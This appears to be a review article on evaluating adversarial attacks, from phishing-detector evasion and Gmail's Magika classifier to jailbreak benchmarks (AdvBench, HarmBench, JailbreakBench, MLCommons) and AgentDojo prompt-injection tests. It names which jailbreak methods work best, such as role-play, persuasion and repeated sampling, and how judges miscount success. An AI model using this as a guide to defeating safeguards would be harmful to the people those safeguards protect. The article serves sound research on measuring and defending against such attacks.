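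To find out what attackers do in practice, researchers examined records from a security company whose phishing detector combines several image classifiers. The detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of web pages in July 2022. The study covered the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often. For these sites, the detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and referred them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through these pages until they had found 100 possible adversarial examples, after about 4,600 pages.

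The phishers had mostly used simple tricks. They had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Many pages combined several tricks. None of these methods requires computing gradients, and phishers have used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues cannot rule out that some of the phishers used gradients. A blurred logo could come from an optimisation program or from somebody's guess, and they say the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. Their sample also contains only pages the detector was unsure about. It leaves out pages the detector confidently judged harmless, and a successful gradient attack could well produce such a page. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and partly effective, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare.

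Attackers may prefer simple tricks because they take fewer resources. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that in an optimisation-based attack, building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace takes more resources than the optimisation itself. Standard scenarios measure only the optimisation, not the work of building such a tool.

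### The contest that rewarded few queries

Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages. The goal was to make seven detectors rate each page as probably harmless without changing how it looked. Teams could submit any page and see each detector's score, as in a black-box scenario. Four teams succeeded with all ten pages against all seven detectors, so they were ranked by the number of queries they made.

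The winners used 320 queries, and the other three teams used 343, 608 and 9,982. The winning attack was therefore the most efficient by query count, the usual measure for black-box attacks. But the winning team had two people and finished on day 42, the last day of the contest, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team automated its attack, so its thousands of queries probably took little human effort.

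Calendar days only roughly measure how much work the winners did, especially because they deliberately waited to see how their rivals did. They first planned an attack that needed many queries, but changed their minds after seeing that the leading team had used only a few hundred. The scoring rule therefore affected how they attacked, whereas a phisher who pays nothing per query would have no reason to spend weeks reducing the number of queries.

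### What outsiders can reach

Attackers can use a method only if they have the access it requires. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could see or change in their systems. The survey answers show that each attack family the researchers examined is possible against at least some systems.

| Attack | Access required | Share of participants reporting it |
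|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Change training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Submit inputs and know the weights | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Submit chosen inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |

The main RobustBench scenarios assume knowledge of the model that real attackers rarely have, while black-box access is common. White-box tests still give a tighter bound on robustness, but a low score is weak evidence of how likely a successful attack is.

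Direct access to training data is also rare. At 71.6% of participants' organisations, outsiders could not access the training data, and at 6.6% it was public. An attacker could instead alter public data before a company collects it, but about 30% of participants used no public data for training, and another 20% used it for less than a tenth of their training set. At most 11% used it for 10% to 30% of their training set, the range where most research concentrates. In an earlier survey of the literature, 13 of 16 poisoning papers and 20 of 32 backdoor papers altered that share of the data.

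Grosse and colleagues conclude that these papers assume too much access. The comparison is weaker evidence against the papers than it seems, because a company that gets half its data from public sources is also exposed to an attack that needs only 10%. Up to 41% of participants used at least that much public data. However, an attacker is unlikely to control all of a company's public sources, and the survey did not measure how much of the data an attacker could alter.

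Limits on queries also differ from those in research. The table compares them with the smallest number of queries that published attacks needed.

| Number of queries | Participants whose systems allow it | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
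| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – | 10 |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% | – | – |

The other 19.1% did not answer. Most systems that accept queries allow either very few or as many as the attacker likes, while most published attacks need a number in between. An attack that needs 500 queries will also work on a system with no limit. Between 17% and 24% of participants' systems would allow 10,000 queries per image, the usual limit in query-based scenarios. More than half would allow fewer than 100 queries or none, so an attacker would need to rely mainly on transfer.

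Input sizes also differ from those in benchmarks. More than half of the participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 features, fewer than the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Inputs as large as ImageNet photographs were uncommon.

These figures have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and most participants worked for companies based in Europe or North America. They also describe only the access that practitioners knew about. An attacker who breaks into a company's network may gain much more access.

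### Does training on unrealistic attacks help?

An unrealistic attack could still be useful if training against it protected a model from realistic ones. It would also save a lot of computation. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, found that realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to produce an example as the fastest unrealistic attack on the same task. They tested whether the faster attacks could replace the slower ones in training, using seven datasets from three domains:

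- Text classification: the unrealistic attack swaps letters and leaves obvious misspellings, while the realistic one replaces words with synonyms.
- Botnet detection, which looks for traffic from networks of hijacked computers: the unrealistic attack is projected gradient descent, which changes the recorded measurements without keeping them consistent. The realistic one preserves the relationships between them, such as the link between the number of packets and the number of bytes.
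- Windows malware detection: the unrealistic attacks change only the numbers that describe a file, while the realistic one alters the file itself and checks that it still works.

The table gives each model's accuracy under a realistic attack. The malware row uses projected gradient descent as the unrealistic attack.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic attack | Trained on realistic attack |
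|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Unrealistic examples gave complete protection for botnet detection, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. Using up to four times as many did not close the gap for text or malware.

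The important factor seems to be whether the two attacks push inputs in similar directions. For botnets, both attacks relied mostly on the same measurement, the number of bytes sent through one commonly used port. Dyrmishi and colleagues scored the similarity of the directions, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. The averages were 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets and about 0.9 for two of the text datasets, but only 0.39 for malware. The realistic malware attack also moved its examples much further from the originals.

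Direction cannot fully explain the results, which differed greatly between the film reviews and the Neris traffic even though their similarity was almost the same. In the text data, the realistic examples were also more spread out than the unrealistic ones, so training on the unrealistic ones left some regions uncovered.

Whether adversarial examples obeyed a domain's rules did not determine whether training on them helped defend against realistic attacks. None of the unrealistic botnet examples obeyed the known rules for valid traffic, but training on them worked. One of the malware attacks obeyed every rule the researchers had written down, and training on it slightly lowered accuracy, to 75.75%. Rejecting impossible inputs is therefore not enough to make a benchmark a good guide to real attacks.

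The perfect botnet scores are uncertain evidence because they come from one realistic attack, and another might do better. The Rbot detector is also poor at ordinary detection, with an AUC of about 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. For malware, the detector was built from decision trees, so the researchers had to compute the gradient examples on a separate neural network. This may have made those examples less useful for training, although two other unrealistic attacks that did not use gradients also failed to help.

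### Gmail's file-type classifier

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) describes a case in which a gradient-based attack was a sensible choice. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to help identify an attachment's type, so that it can send the file to the right malware scanner. An attacker who fools Magika may not have to fool the right scanner, because Gmail sends the file to one designed for a different type.

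Google had published Magika with the same weights that Gmail was using, so any attacker could have run a white-box attack. By changing at most 13 bytes, the researchers made Magika misidentify 90% of test files from seven common types while keeping the files valid. With Gmail's permission, they also sent one malicious file through the real system to their own account. The file also had to get past several other checks, so the 90% applies only to Magika, not to Gmail's defences as a whole. The study gives no evidence that criminals had used the method.

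Nasr and colleagues measured each attack by the number of bytes it changed, although they say that a limit on this number is unrealistic. Limiting changes to an image makes sense partly because people decide what the image shows and might notice heavy changes. Malware is malicious if it does harm, however many bytes differ from an earlier version, and changing 100 bytes is not necessarily more obvious than changing ten. Nasr and colleagues kept the measure because it indicates how fragile a model is and lets them compare defences.

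How the defences compared depended heavily on what the attacker knew. Retraining Magika from a different random start cut the success rate of a ten-byte attack from at least 90% to 35%, but attackers could regain much of that success by training several substitute models of their own. Adversarial training, the most successful approach on RobustBench, was poorly suited to Magika. Training against changes of up to 15 bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%, and attacks that changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded almost every time.

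The defence that Google adopted scrambles the input with a secret key before the network processes it. Even an attacker who had trained hundreds of substitute models needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. An attacker who obtained the key and the weights could still break the defence, so it would score poorly on a white-box benchmark that provided both. It was a reasonable choice for Gmail because Google can keep a key secret and replace it if it leaks.

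### When robustness is worth its cost

The Gmail case suggests judging a defence by the system around it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), make this argument for companies in general. They start with a simple calculation. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a robust one is less accurate by z, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. If every attack fools the ordinary model, the robust model handles attacks as well as ordinary inputs, and all errors cost the same, then the two models break even when

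$$z = pA$$

If a standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This threshold doesn't account for the extra cost of training the robust model.

The calculation is generous to robust models, which do considerably worse on attacked images than on ordinary ones. If the robust model labels a share R of attacked inputs correctly, and an error caused by an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes

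$$(1-p)\,z = k\,p\,R$$

MeanSparse has a robust accuracy of 73.10% but is 5.9 points less accurate on ordinary images than the best ordinary classifier. If a successful attack did as much harm as an ordinary mistake, attacks would need to make up about 7.5% of all inputs before MeanSparse became the better choice. If it did 100 times as much harm, 0.08% would be enough. The value of robustness therefore depends mostly on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do, and standard scenarios include neither. The 73.10% also assumes that attackers stay within the 8/255 limit, and robustness would be worth less against attackers who ignore it.

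Raff and colleagues then judge which threats a typical company should worry about. They consider evasion realistic when the attacker has limited knowledge. They consider white-box attacks generally impractical, because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. They regard poisoning as unlikely and think existing privacy methods can deal with most attempts to extract data from a model. These ratings are their own estimates. Poisoning looks easier than they suggest, given the finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model.

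Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight well-known attacks described as real. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and computer-generated video to pass a face-recognition check at a Chinese tax office, and stole $77 million. For this case, they recommend fingerprints or in-person registration instead of a more robust face classifier. Across the eight cases, they found robust models most useful where somebody had already stolen a company's data, or where customers received a copy of the model and could take it apart. Magika is in a similar position because its weights are published. Raff and colleagues also advise governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to take robustness seriously, because they attract attackers with more resources.

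Raff and colleagues still see scientific value in the standard attacks, which help show what a model has learned. For security, they want benchmarks whose threat models are closer to actual use, and they note that researchers have no ready-made benchmark for studying an entire system. They do not design one, but the other studies suggest some of its features. Gilmer and colleagues propose testing defences on kinds of changes the developers did not see during training. Apruzzese and colleagues would count the attacker's time and expertise as well as queries, and the survey by Grosse and colleagues supports tests that allow the attacker fewer than 100 queries, or none.

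Results would be harder to compare if benchmarks used expert attackers or production systems. The maintainers of a leaderboard can run AutoAttack on every entry, but they cannot repeat weeks of work by a team of experts each time. Production systems also change. For example, Google altered Gmail's classifier because of the attack on Magika, so researchers can no longer test new attacks against the earlier version.

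## Standard test sets for attacks on language models and agents

Researchers who study attacks on language models also reuse each other's tests, but often they share only a list of harmful requests. They choose their own judge, number of attempts and target models for each paper. For one well-known attack on one model, published success rates range from 3% to 88%.

### From labelled images to judged responses

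A jailbreak test starts with a list of requests that a model should refuse. For each request, the attacker writes a prompt meant to get a harmful response anyway. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, decides whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate is normally the share of requests for which the attack succeeded.

| Field | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Typical jailbreak test |
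|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 10,000 photographs | 50 to 500 harmful requests |
| What decides success | A label fixed in advance | A judge's verdict on each response |
| Permitted change | At most 8/255 per value | Any text |
| Attacker knowledge | White-box | White-box or black-box |
| Attack procedure | AutoAttack | No standard procedure |
| Metric | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, define the attacker's task as finding a prompt P for which

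$$\text{JUDGE}\big(\text{LLM}(P),\,G\big)=\text{True},\qquad P\in\mathcal{T}^*$$

Here G is the harmful goal, LLM(P) is the model's response, and 𝒯\* is the set of all possible texts of any length. Unlike the perturbation set Δ, which it replaces, 𝒯\* doesn't limit what the attacker can submit. Some researchers propose restoring a limit, but the usual test sets have none. JailbreakBench only bars attackers from changing the developer's instructions to the model and from writing the start of its response.

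Zou, Wang and colleagues explain in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that they saw no need to limit changes to the prompt. People can see almost any change to text, so there is no equivalent of an imperceptible perturbation, and no rewording should make a harmful response acceptable. Image tests need a limit because large changes can alter the true label, but this problem mostly disappears when the right answer is always to refuse. An attacker could still replace the request with a harmless one that the model will answer, so the judge has to compare the response with the original goal.

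The judge also makes success less certain in a jailbreak test than in an image attack, which works if a small change to a photograph produces a wrong label. The judge may flag a harmless response or miss a harmful one, so the measured success rate can be too high or too low.

### AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Three lists of requests from 2023 and 2024 became conventional.

| | AdvBench (2023) | HarmBench (2024) | JailbreakBench (2024) |
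|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 instructions and 500 exact strings | 510 | 100, plus 100 harmless ones |
| Attacks in the first tests | 4 | 18 | 4 |
| Target models | Mainly Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B | 33 models | Vicuna-13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Judge | Exact match for strings; a "reasonable attempt" for instructions | A Llama 2 13B model trained for the purpose | Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt |

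Zou and colleagues created AdvBench to test their own attack. They wrote 100 strings and 50 instructions by hand, then repeatedly showed five of them to a language model without safety training and asked for ten more. This method produces a long list quickly, but the items tend to repeat. Many later papers use a subset of 50 instructions without duplicates or near-duplicates.

To choose the requests in *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote requests for behaviour that would break laws or widely held norms. They removed requests that many people might make for good reasons. They also wanted some requests where a model could do more harm than a search engine. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 random requests from each of several lists, and found them for 50% of the AdvBench sample but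 for none of the sampled HarmBench requests that came with specific background information.

HarmBench was also a response to incompatible tests. Mazeika and colleagues found nine different evaluation set-ups in ten papers. One easily overlooked difference was the length of the model's response, which alone could change the success rate by up to 30% when a judge only looks for certain phrases. They therefore fixed the length at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and JailbreakBench later fixed it at 150.

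JailbreakBench took 18 of its 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. The other 55 are new. It also includes 100 harmless requests on the same topics, so that researchers can notice when a defence refuses everything.

The JailbreakBench website reuses RobustBench's code, but Chao and colleagues did not adopt a standard attack like AutoAttack. They expected good attacks to differ between defences, so they fixed the requests, model settings and judge and left the attack open. This allows adaptive attacks, which usually make results harder to compare.

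To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 responses to jailbreak prompts, added 100 harmless examples, and compared the verdicts of six automated judges with these labels.

| Judge | Agreement with labels | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
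| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

They chose Llama 3 70B over GPT-4 because anyone can download its weights, while OpenAI could change or withdraw GPT-4.

### What researchers use in 2026

Researchers still use the old lists, mostly with newer judges and target models. They began reusing JailbreakBench's requests and judge within two months of its release, for the same reason that they reuse 8/255. *LatentBreak* (2025), which proposes a new attack, uses HarmBench's judge partly so that future researchers can compare their results with its own.

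*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) uses all 100 JailbreakBench requests, but its judge is Qwen3.8-27B and its targets include Gemma 4 31B. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues still test attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both from 2023, along with the newer Qwen3. They use the 50-request subset of AdvBench.

The lists may have become too easy for testing detectors of harmful prompts. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, trained a small program to detect such prompts, partly on JailbreakBench requests. The program detected 99.4% of AdvBench prompts and 98.8% of HarmBench prompts, but logistic regression, one of the simplest classification methods, did as well or better on every detection measure. A near-perfect score on these lists is therefore weak evidence for a sophisticated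 detector. The lists also share some requests, so the tests are not fully independent.

Developers can also train a model to refuse the prompts on a public list, and a lower attack success rate may then reflect familiarity with the test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this weakness in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. The attacker can send the model one prompt and has no access to its weights or hidden instructions. Each of 264 harmful requests goes to the model twice over, first in its plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The same judge scores both sets of responses. The main result is the resilience gap:

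$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe share on plain requests} - \text{safe share under attack}$$

A model that responds safely to 95% of plain requests and 80% of rewritten ones has a gap of 15 percentage points.

The requests cover eleven kinds of harm, with 24 for each. They were selected from about 12,000 public prompts in MLCommons' general safety benchmark. Maple and colleagues ran these prompts on 12 models and kept the ones that drew an unsafe response from at least two, which they took as evidence that the request could do harm. They then favoured prompts that most models handled safely, since an attack needs safeguards to overcome. Two reviewers made the final choice. The requests are therefore not a random sample of harmful requests.

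The judge gives each response two scores from 0 to 2. One measures how far the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the other measures how much practical help it gives. For most kinds of harm, a score of 2 on either makes the response unsafe, so a response that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it still fails. For privacy violations and sexual content, only the score for practical help applies.

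The benchmark leaves out a lot:

- Conversations with several turns, images, agents and attacks on training all require different kinds of access or test procedures.
- With closed models, MLCommons could not control what the provider did with the prompts, and the terms of service might forbid such tests.
- Legal, medical, financial and electoral advice only needs a disclaimer to pass, and someone using a jailbreak has already chosen to ignore disclaimers.
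- One of the twelve attacks gave results that the judge could not score properly, so the published figures cover eleven.

MLCommons also keeps the attack prompts secret, both to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on them.

The eight models that completed the test all have public weights. Maple and colleagues selected models by recent downloads, with at most one per company in each of two size classes. The overall share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack.

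| Kind of harm | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The models were best at refusing plain requests about violent crimes and weapons, and attacks weakened these refusals the most. The baselines come from small samples. With 24 requests and eight models, 1.56% is three of 192 responses.

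The gap also varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Three of the eight models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or responded in a form that the judge could not decode. The results do not show which of these happened.

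One of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped to generate prompts for one attack, which may have made its gap look larger. MLCommons had meant to exclude such models but noticed the overlap only after running the tests.

The headline figure of 18.65% is an average over attacks, whereas AutoAttack counts a failure if any of its attacks works. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while several other categories stayed between 12.0% and 14.9%. An attacker who knew this would use role-play, so the average understates the risk from someone who can choose the method.

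Judge errors make the absolute figures uncertain. The judge passed 16.4% of the responses that humans labeled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they labeled safe. With these error rates, it would flag 37.9% of the benchmark's own responses even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65% under attack, so the two rates cannot both hold there. The human-labeled responses were probably harder to judge, which leaves the error rate in the actual test unknown. Most of the human-labeled responses also had only one reviewer.

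Maple and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as precise. They also say the overall gap should not be compared with the 19.8 points in version 0.5, because the models, requests, attacks and judge have all changed.

### One attack, eight scores

The problem is larger when different teams run the tests. GCG, the automated attack that Zou and colleagues introduced with AdvBench, adds optimised text to a request. The scores below are for GCG against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The last three come from Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the attack once and judged the results in three ways.

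| Requests | Judge or success rule | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, first 100, each with its own added text | A reasonable attempt to comply | 56% |
| AdvBench, 25, all with the same added text | A reasonable attempt to comply | 88% |
| AdvBench, 100 others, with that same text | A reasonable attempt to comply | 84% |
| HarmBench | HarmBench's trained judge | 31.8% |
| JailbreakBench, 100 | Llama 3 70B | 3% |
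| AdvBench, 50 | No refusal phrase | 34% |
| AdvBench, 50 | Qwen3 30B, scoring usefulness | 18% |
| AdvBench, 50 | A classifier trained on human preferences | 4% |

Chao and colleagues attribute their low figure mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Both changed at once, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the attack for half as many steps as in the original AdvBench tests.

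### What counts as success

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success even if the model gets the details wrong, because it is meant to test the safeguards and not the model's knowledge. StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, looks for useful harmful information instead. A judge rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the response is, each from 1 to 5, and sets r to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise:

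$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Nguyen and colleagues used these instructions with Qwen3 30B and counted scores above 0.5 as successes. A response rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and fails, while one rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and passes. A weak model that willingly gives useless instructions would count as broken under HarmBench's rule but not under this one.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models with 50 requests each. The table gives average success rates over the three models.

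| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 30B, scoring usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the worst according to the third. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses that Nguyen and colleagues examined, the model had just translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help the attacker. The trained classifier differs from the phrase search in more than strictness, since it counted no successes for fictional scenarios. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the third judge against independent labels, and some of the attacks used the same Qwen3 model as that judge to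 write or select prompts.

Even a single judge can treat two models unequally. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show this with a simple formula. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful responses the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless ones it flags, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

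In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against both models, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. With 100 responses per model, the counts would be:

| | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 46% |
| Model B | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% |

Model A looks much safer only because of the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

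### How many attempts the attacker gets

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A paper that allows ten attempts would therefore report about eight times the success rate of a paper that allows one, for the same attack.

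The calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of success. If instead 5% of requests always work and the rest never do, the average success rate is still 5% for one attempt, but it stays at 5% after ten. Two attacks with equal single-attempt scores can therefore have very different scores after ten attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect when they changed how randomly Llama 2 chose its words. The average success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the successes spread over more requests as randomness increased, so the rate over 49 attempts rose.

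Unequal numbers of attempts have affected published comparisons. Huang et al. reported 89% success for their method against Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG. Their method generated 392 responses per request and selected the most promising one, while GCG was scored on a single response. With 392 independent attempts, a 1% chance of success on each gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

Repeating the plain request can work almost as well as a sophisticated attack. In a study by Chu et al., the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached a success rate of 88% against Llama 2 7B with about 50 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests 50 times each, with the randomness set high, and reached 83%. The judges were not identical, so the five-point difference means little. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a new attack should beat this baseline.

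A model that refuses a request once won't necessarily keep refusing it. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues took plain requests that Llama 2 had refused when asked once and repeated each one 100 times at an ordinary level of randomness. After 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% when measured by the search for refusal phrases, 80% by the trained classifier and 50% by the usefulness judge. One researcher who read the responses put it at about 42%.

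More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is 63%. This probably explains part of the 100% figure, since some of the flagged responses were incoherent.

The number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while an attack based on fictional scenarios scored 32% with one response. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five responses, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the fictional-scenario attack scored 66%. The rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five, so the limit on responses may not account for the whole change.

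As with image classifiers, different versions of an attack can succeed on different inputs, so the score of the best single version can miss weaknesses. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found this pattern in two families of jailbreaks and recommends reporting results over the whole range of versions. If only the best version's score is reported, a developer might fix only the weaknesses that version exposes.

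### Which requests are harmful

A high attack success rate may mean that the requests were harmless. Chu et al. wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' policies. Without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with up to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova et al. read the requests and found that many were innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were acceptable. Chu et al. had concluded from the results in this category that OpenAI's models were failing to enforce a stated ban.

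A model that responds helpfully to innocent requests would look unsafe on such a list, while one that refuses too much would look secure. JailbreakBench's harmless requests help detect excessive refusal. Most attacks in the benchmark's first tests failed to break Llama 2, but the model refused more than 60% of the harmless requests.

### AgentDojo's simulated tasks

Agents are language models that can use tools, for example to read messages or make payments. In a prompt-injection test, the user is honest and the attacker hides instructions in data that the agent retrieves. Refusing every request is not an acceptable defence, because the user still needs the task done.

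AgentDojo is a common benchmark for this problem. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, use its four original sets of simulated tasks, which involve Slack, banking, office work and travel. Each attacked case combines a legitimate task with a task that the attacker wants done. After the run, one program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and another checks whether it completed the attacker's. Researchers can then report three figures:

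- the attack success rate
- the share of user tasks completed under attack
- the share completed without an attack

An agent that does nothing scores zero on all three.

Checking an agent's actions avoids many of the arguments about which responses are harmful, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Maple and colleagues cite WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, which separates attacks that only divert the agent from those that achieve the attacker's whole goal. If an attack diverts an agent in eight of ten runs but achieves the attacker's whole goal in only two, its success rate could be reported as 80% or 20%.

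AgentDojo's built-in attacks are fixed templates, written without knowledge of the defence under test. They are easy to rerun on every new defence, but a defence can do well by detecting their wording. He et al. found that static attacks had low success rates against some defences, while adaptive attacks on the same defences succeeded up to 50% of the time. However, they ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases selected as vulnerable, compared with 420 cases for the static attacks.

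## The dispute over bounded test problems for language models

The 8/255 limit gave image researchers a small, exact problem that anyone could work on. Tests of language models rarely limit what the attacker may write, and researchers disagree about whether to bring such limits back. Supporters of narrow problems say nobody can measure progress without them. Opponents reply that people who attack chatbots can type anything, so a defence that works only within an artificial limit offers no real protection.

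### Why the image limit does not carry over

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most pessimistic account in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which first appeared in 2025 under a milder title. Two of the four researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had earlier helped to break many defences for image classifiers. The four point out that even robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade, and they argue that language models raise problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

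Like Zou and colleagues before them, Rando and colleagues argue that image tests need a limit because the right answer depends on the input, while some responses to a jailbreak are unacceptable whatever the prompt. The two conditions for a successful attack are:

$$\text{image: } C(x+\delta)\neq O(x)\ \text{ and }\ O(x+\delta)=O(x) \qquad\qquad \text{jailbreak: } \mathrm{LLM}(P)\in H$$

Here O(x) is the label people would give to image x, and H is the set of harmful responses. The perturbation budget is a rough way to ensure that O(x + δ) = O(x). The jailbreak condition does not require P to resemble an original prompt, so a limit on the prompt would have nothing to preserve.

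Without a limit, researchers lose a common measure of the attacker's strength. They have also begun to consider attackers who can retrain the model. This would be pointless for an image classifier, since anyone can train one to be inaccurate, but an attacker who retrains a language model until it stops refusing can extract harmful knowledge it already had. Some researchers therefore try to build models that resist retraining as well as jailbreaks. To test one, they have to search over changes to its weights, which often involve 1,000 times as many numbers as an attack on the input.

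Some attacks technically succeed but give the attacker nothing new, such as a prompt that contains harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. Rando and colleagues see no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

The problems are harder to solve partly because text consists of separate tokens. An attacker can raise a pixel value by 1/255 but can't change a word by a tiny amount, so gradients are less useful for finding attacks. Harm also has no mathematical definition, so attack programs usually optimise a stand-in, such as the probability that the response begins by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues say that people still find better attacks than programs do. This is a problem for defenders too, because adversarial training and AutoAttack both rely on programs that find strong attacks without human help.

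Evaluation becomes circular when a defence resembles the judge. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful responses and the judge flags 80 of them. A defence that filters responses with the same judge blocks those 80. The other 20 reach the attacker, but the judge doesn't flag them, so the measured attack success rate is zero.

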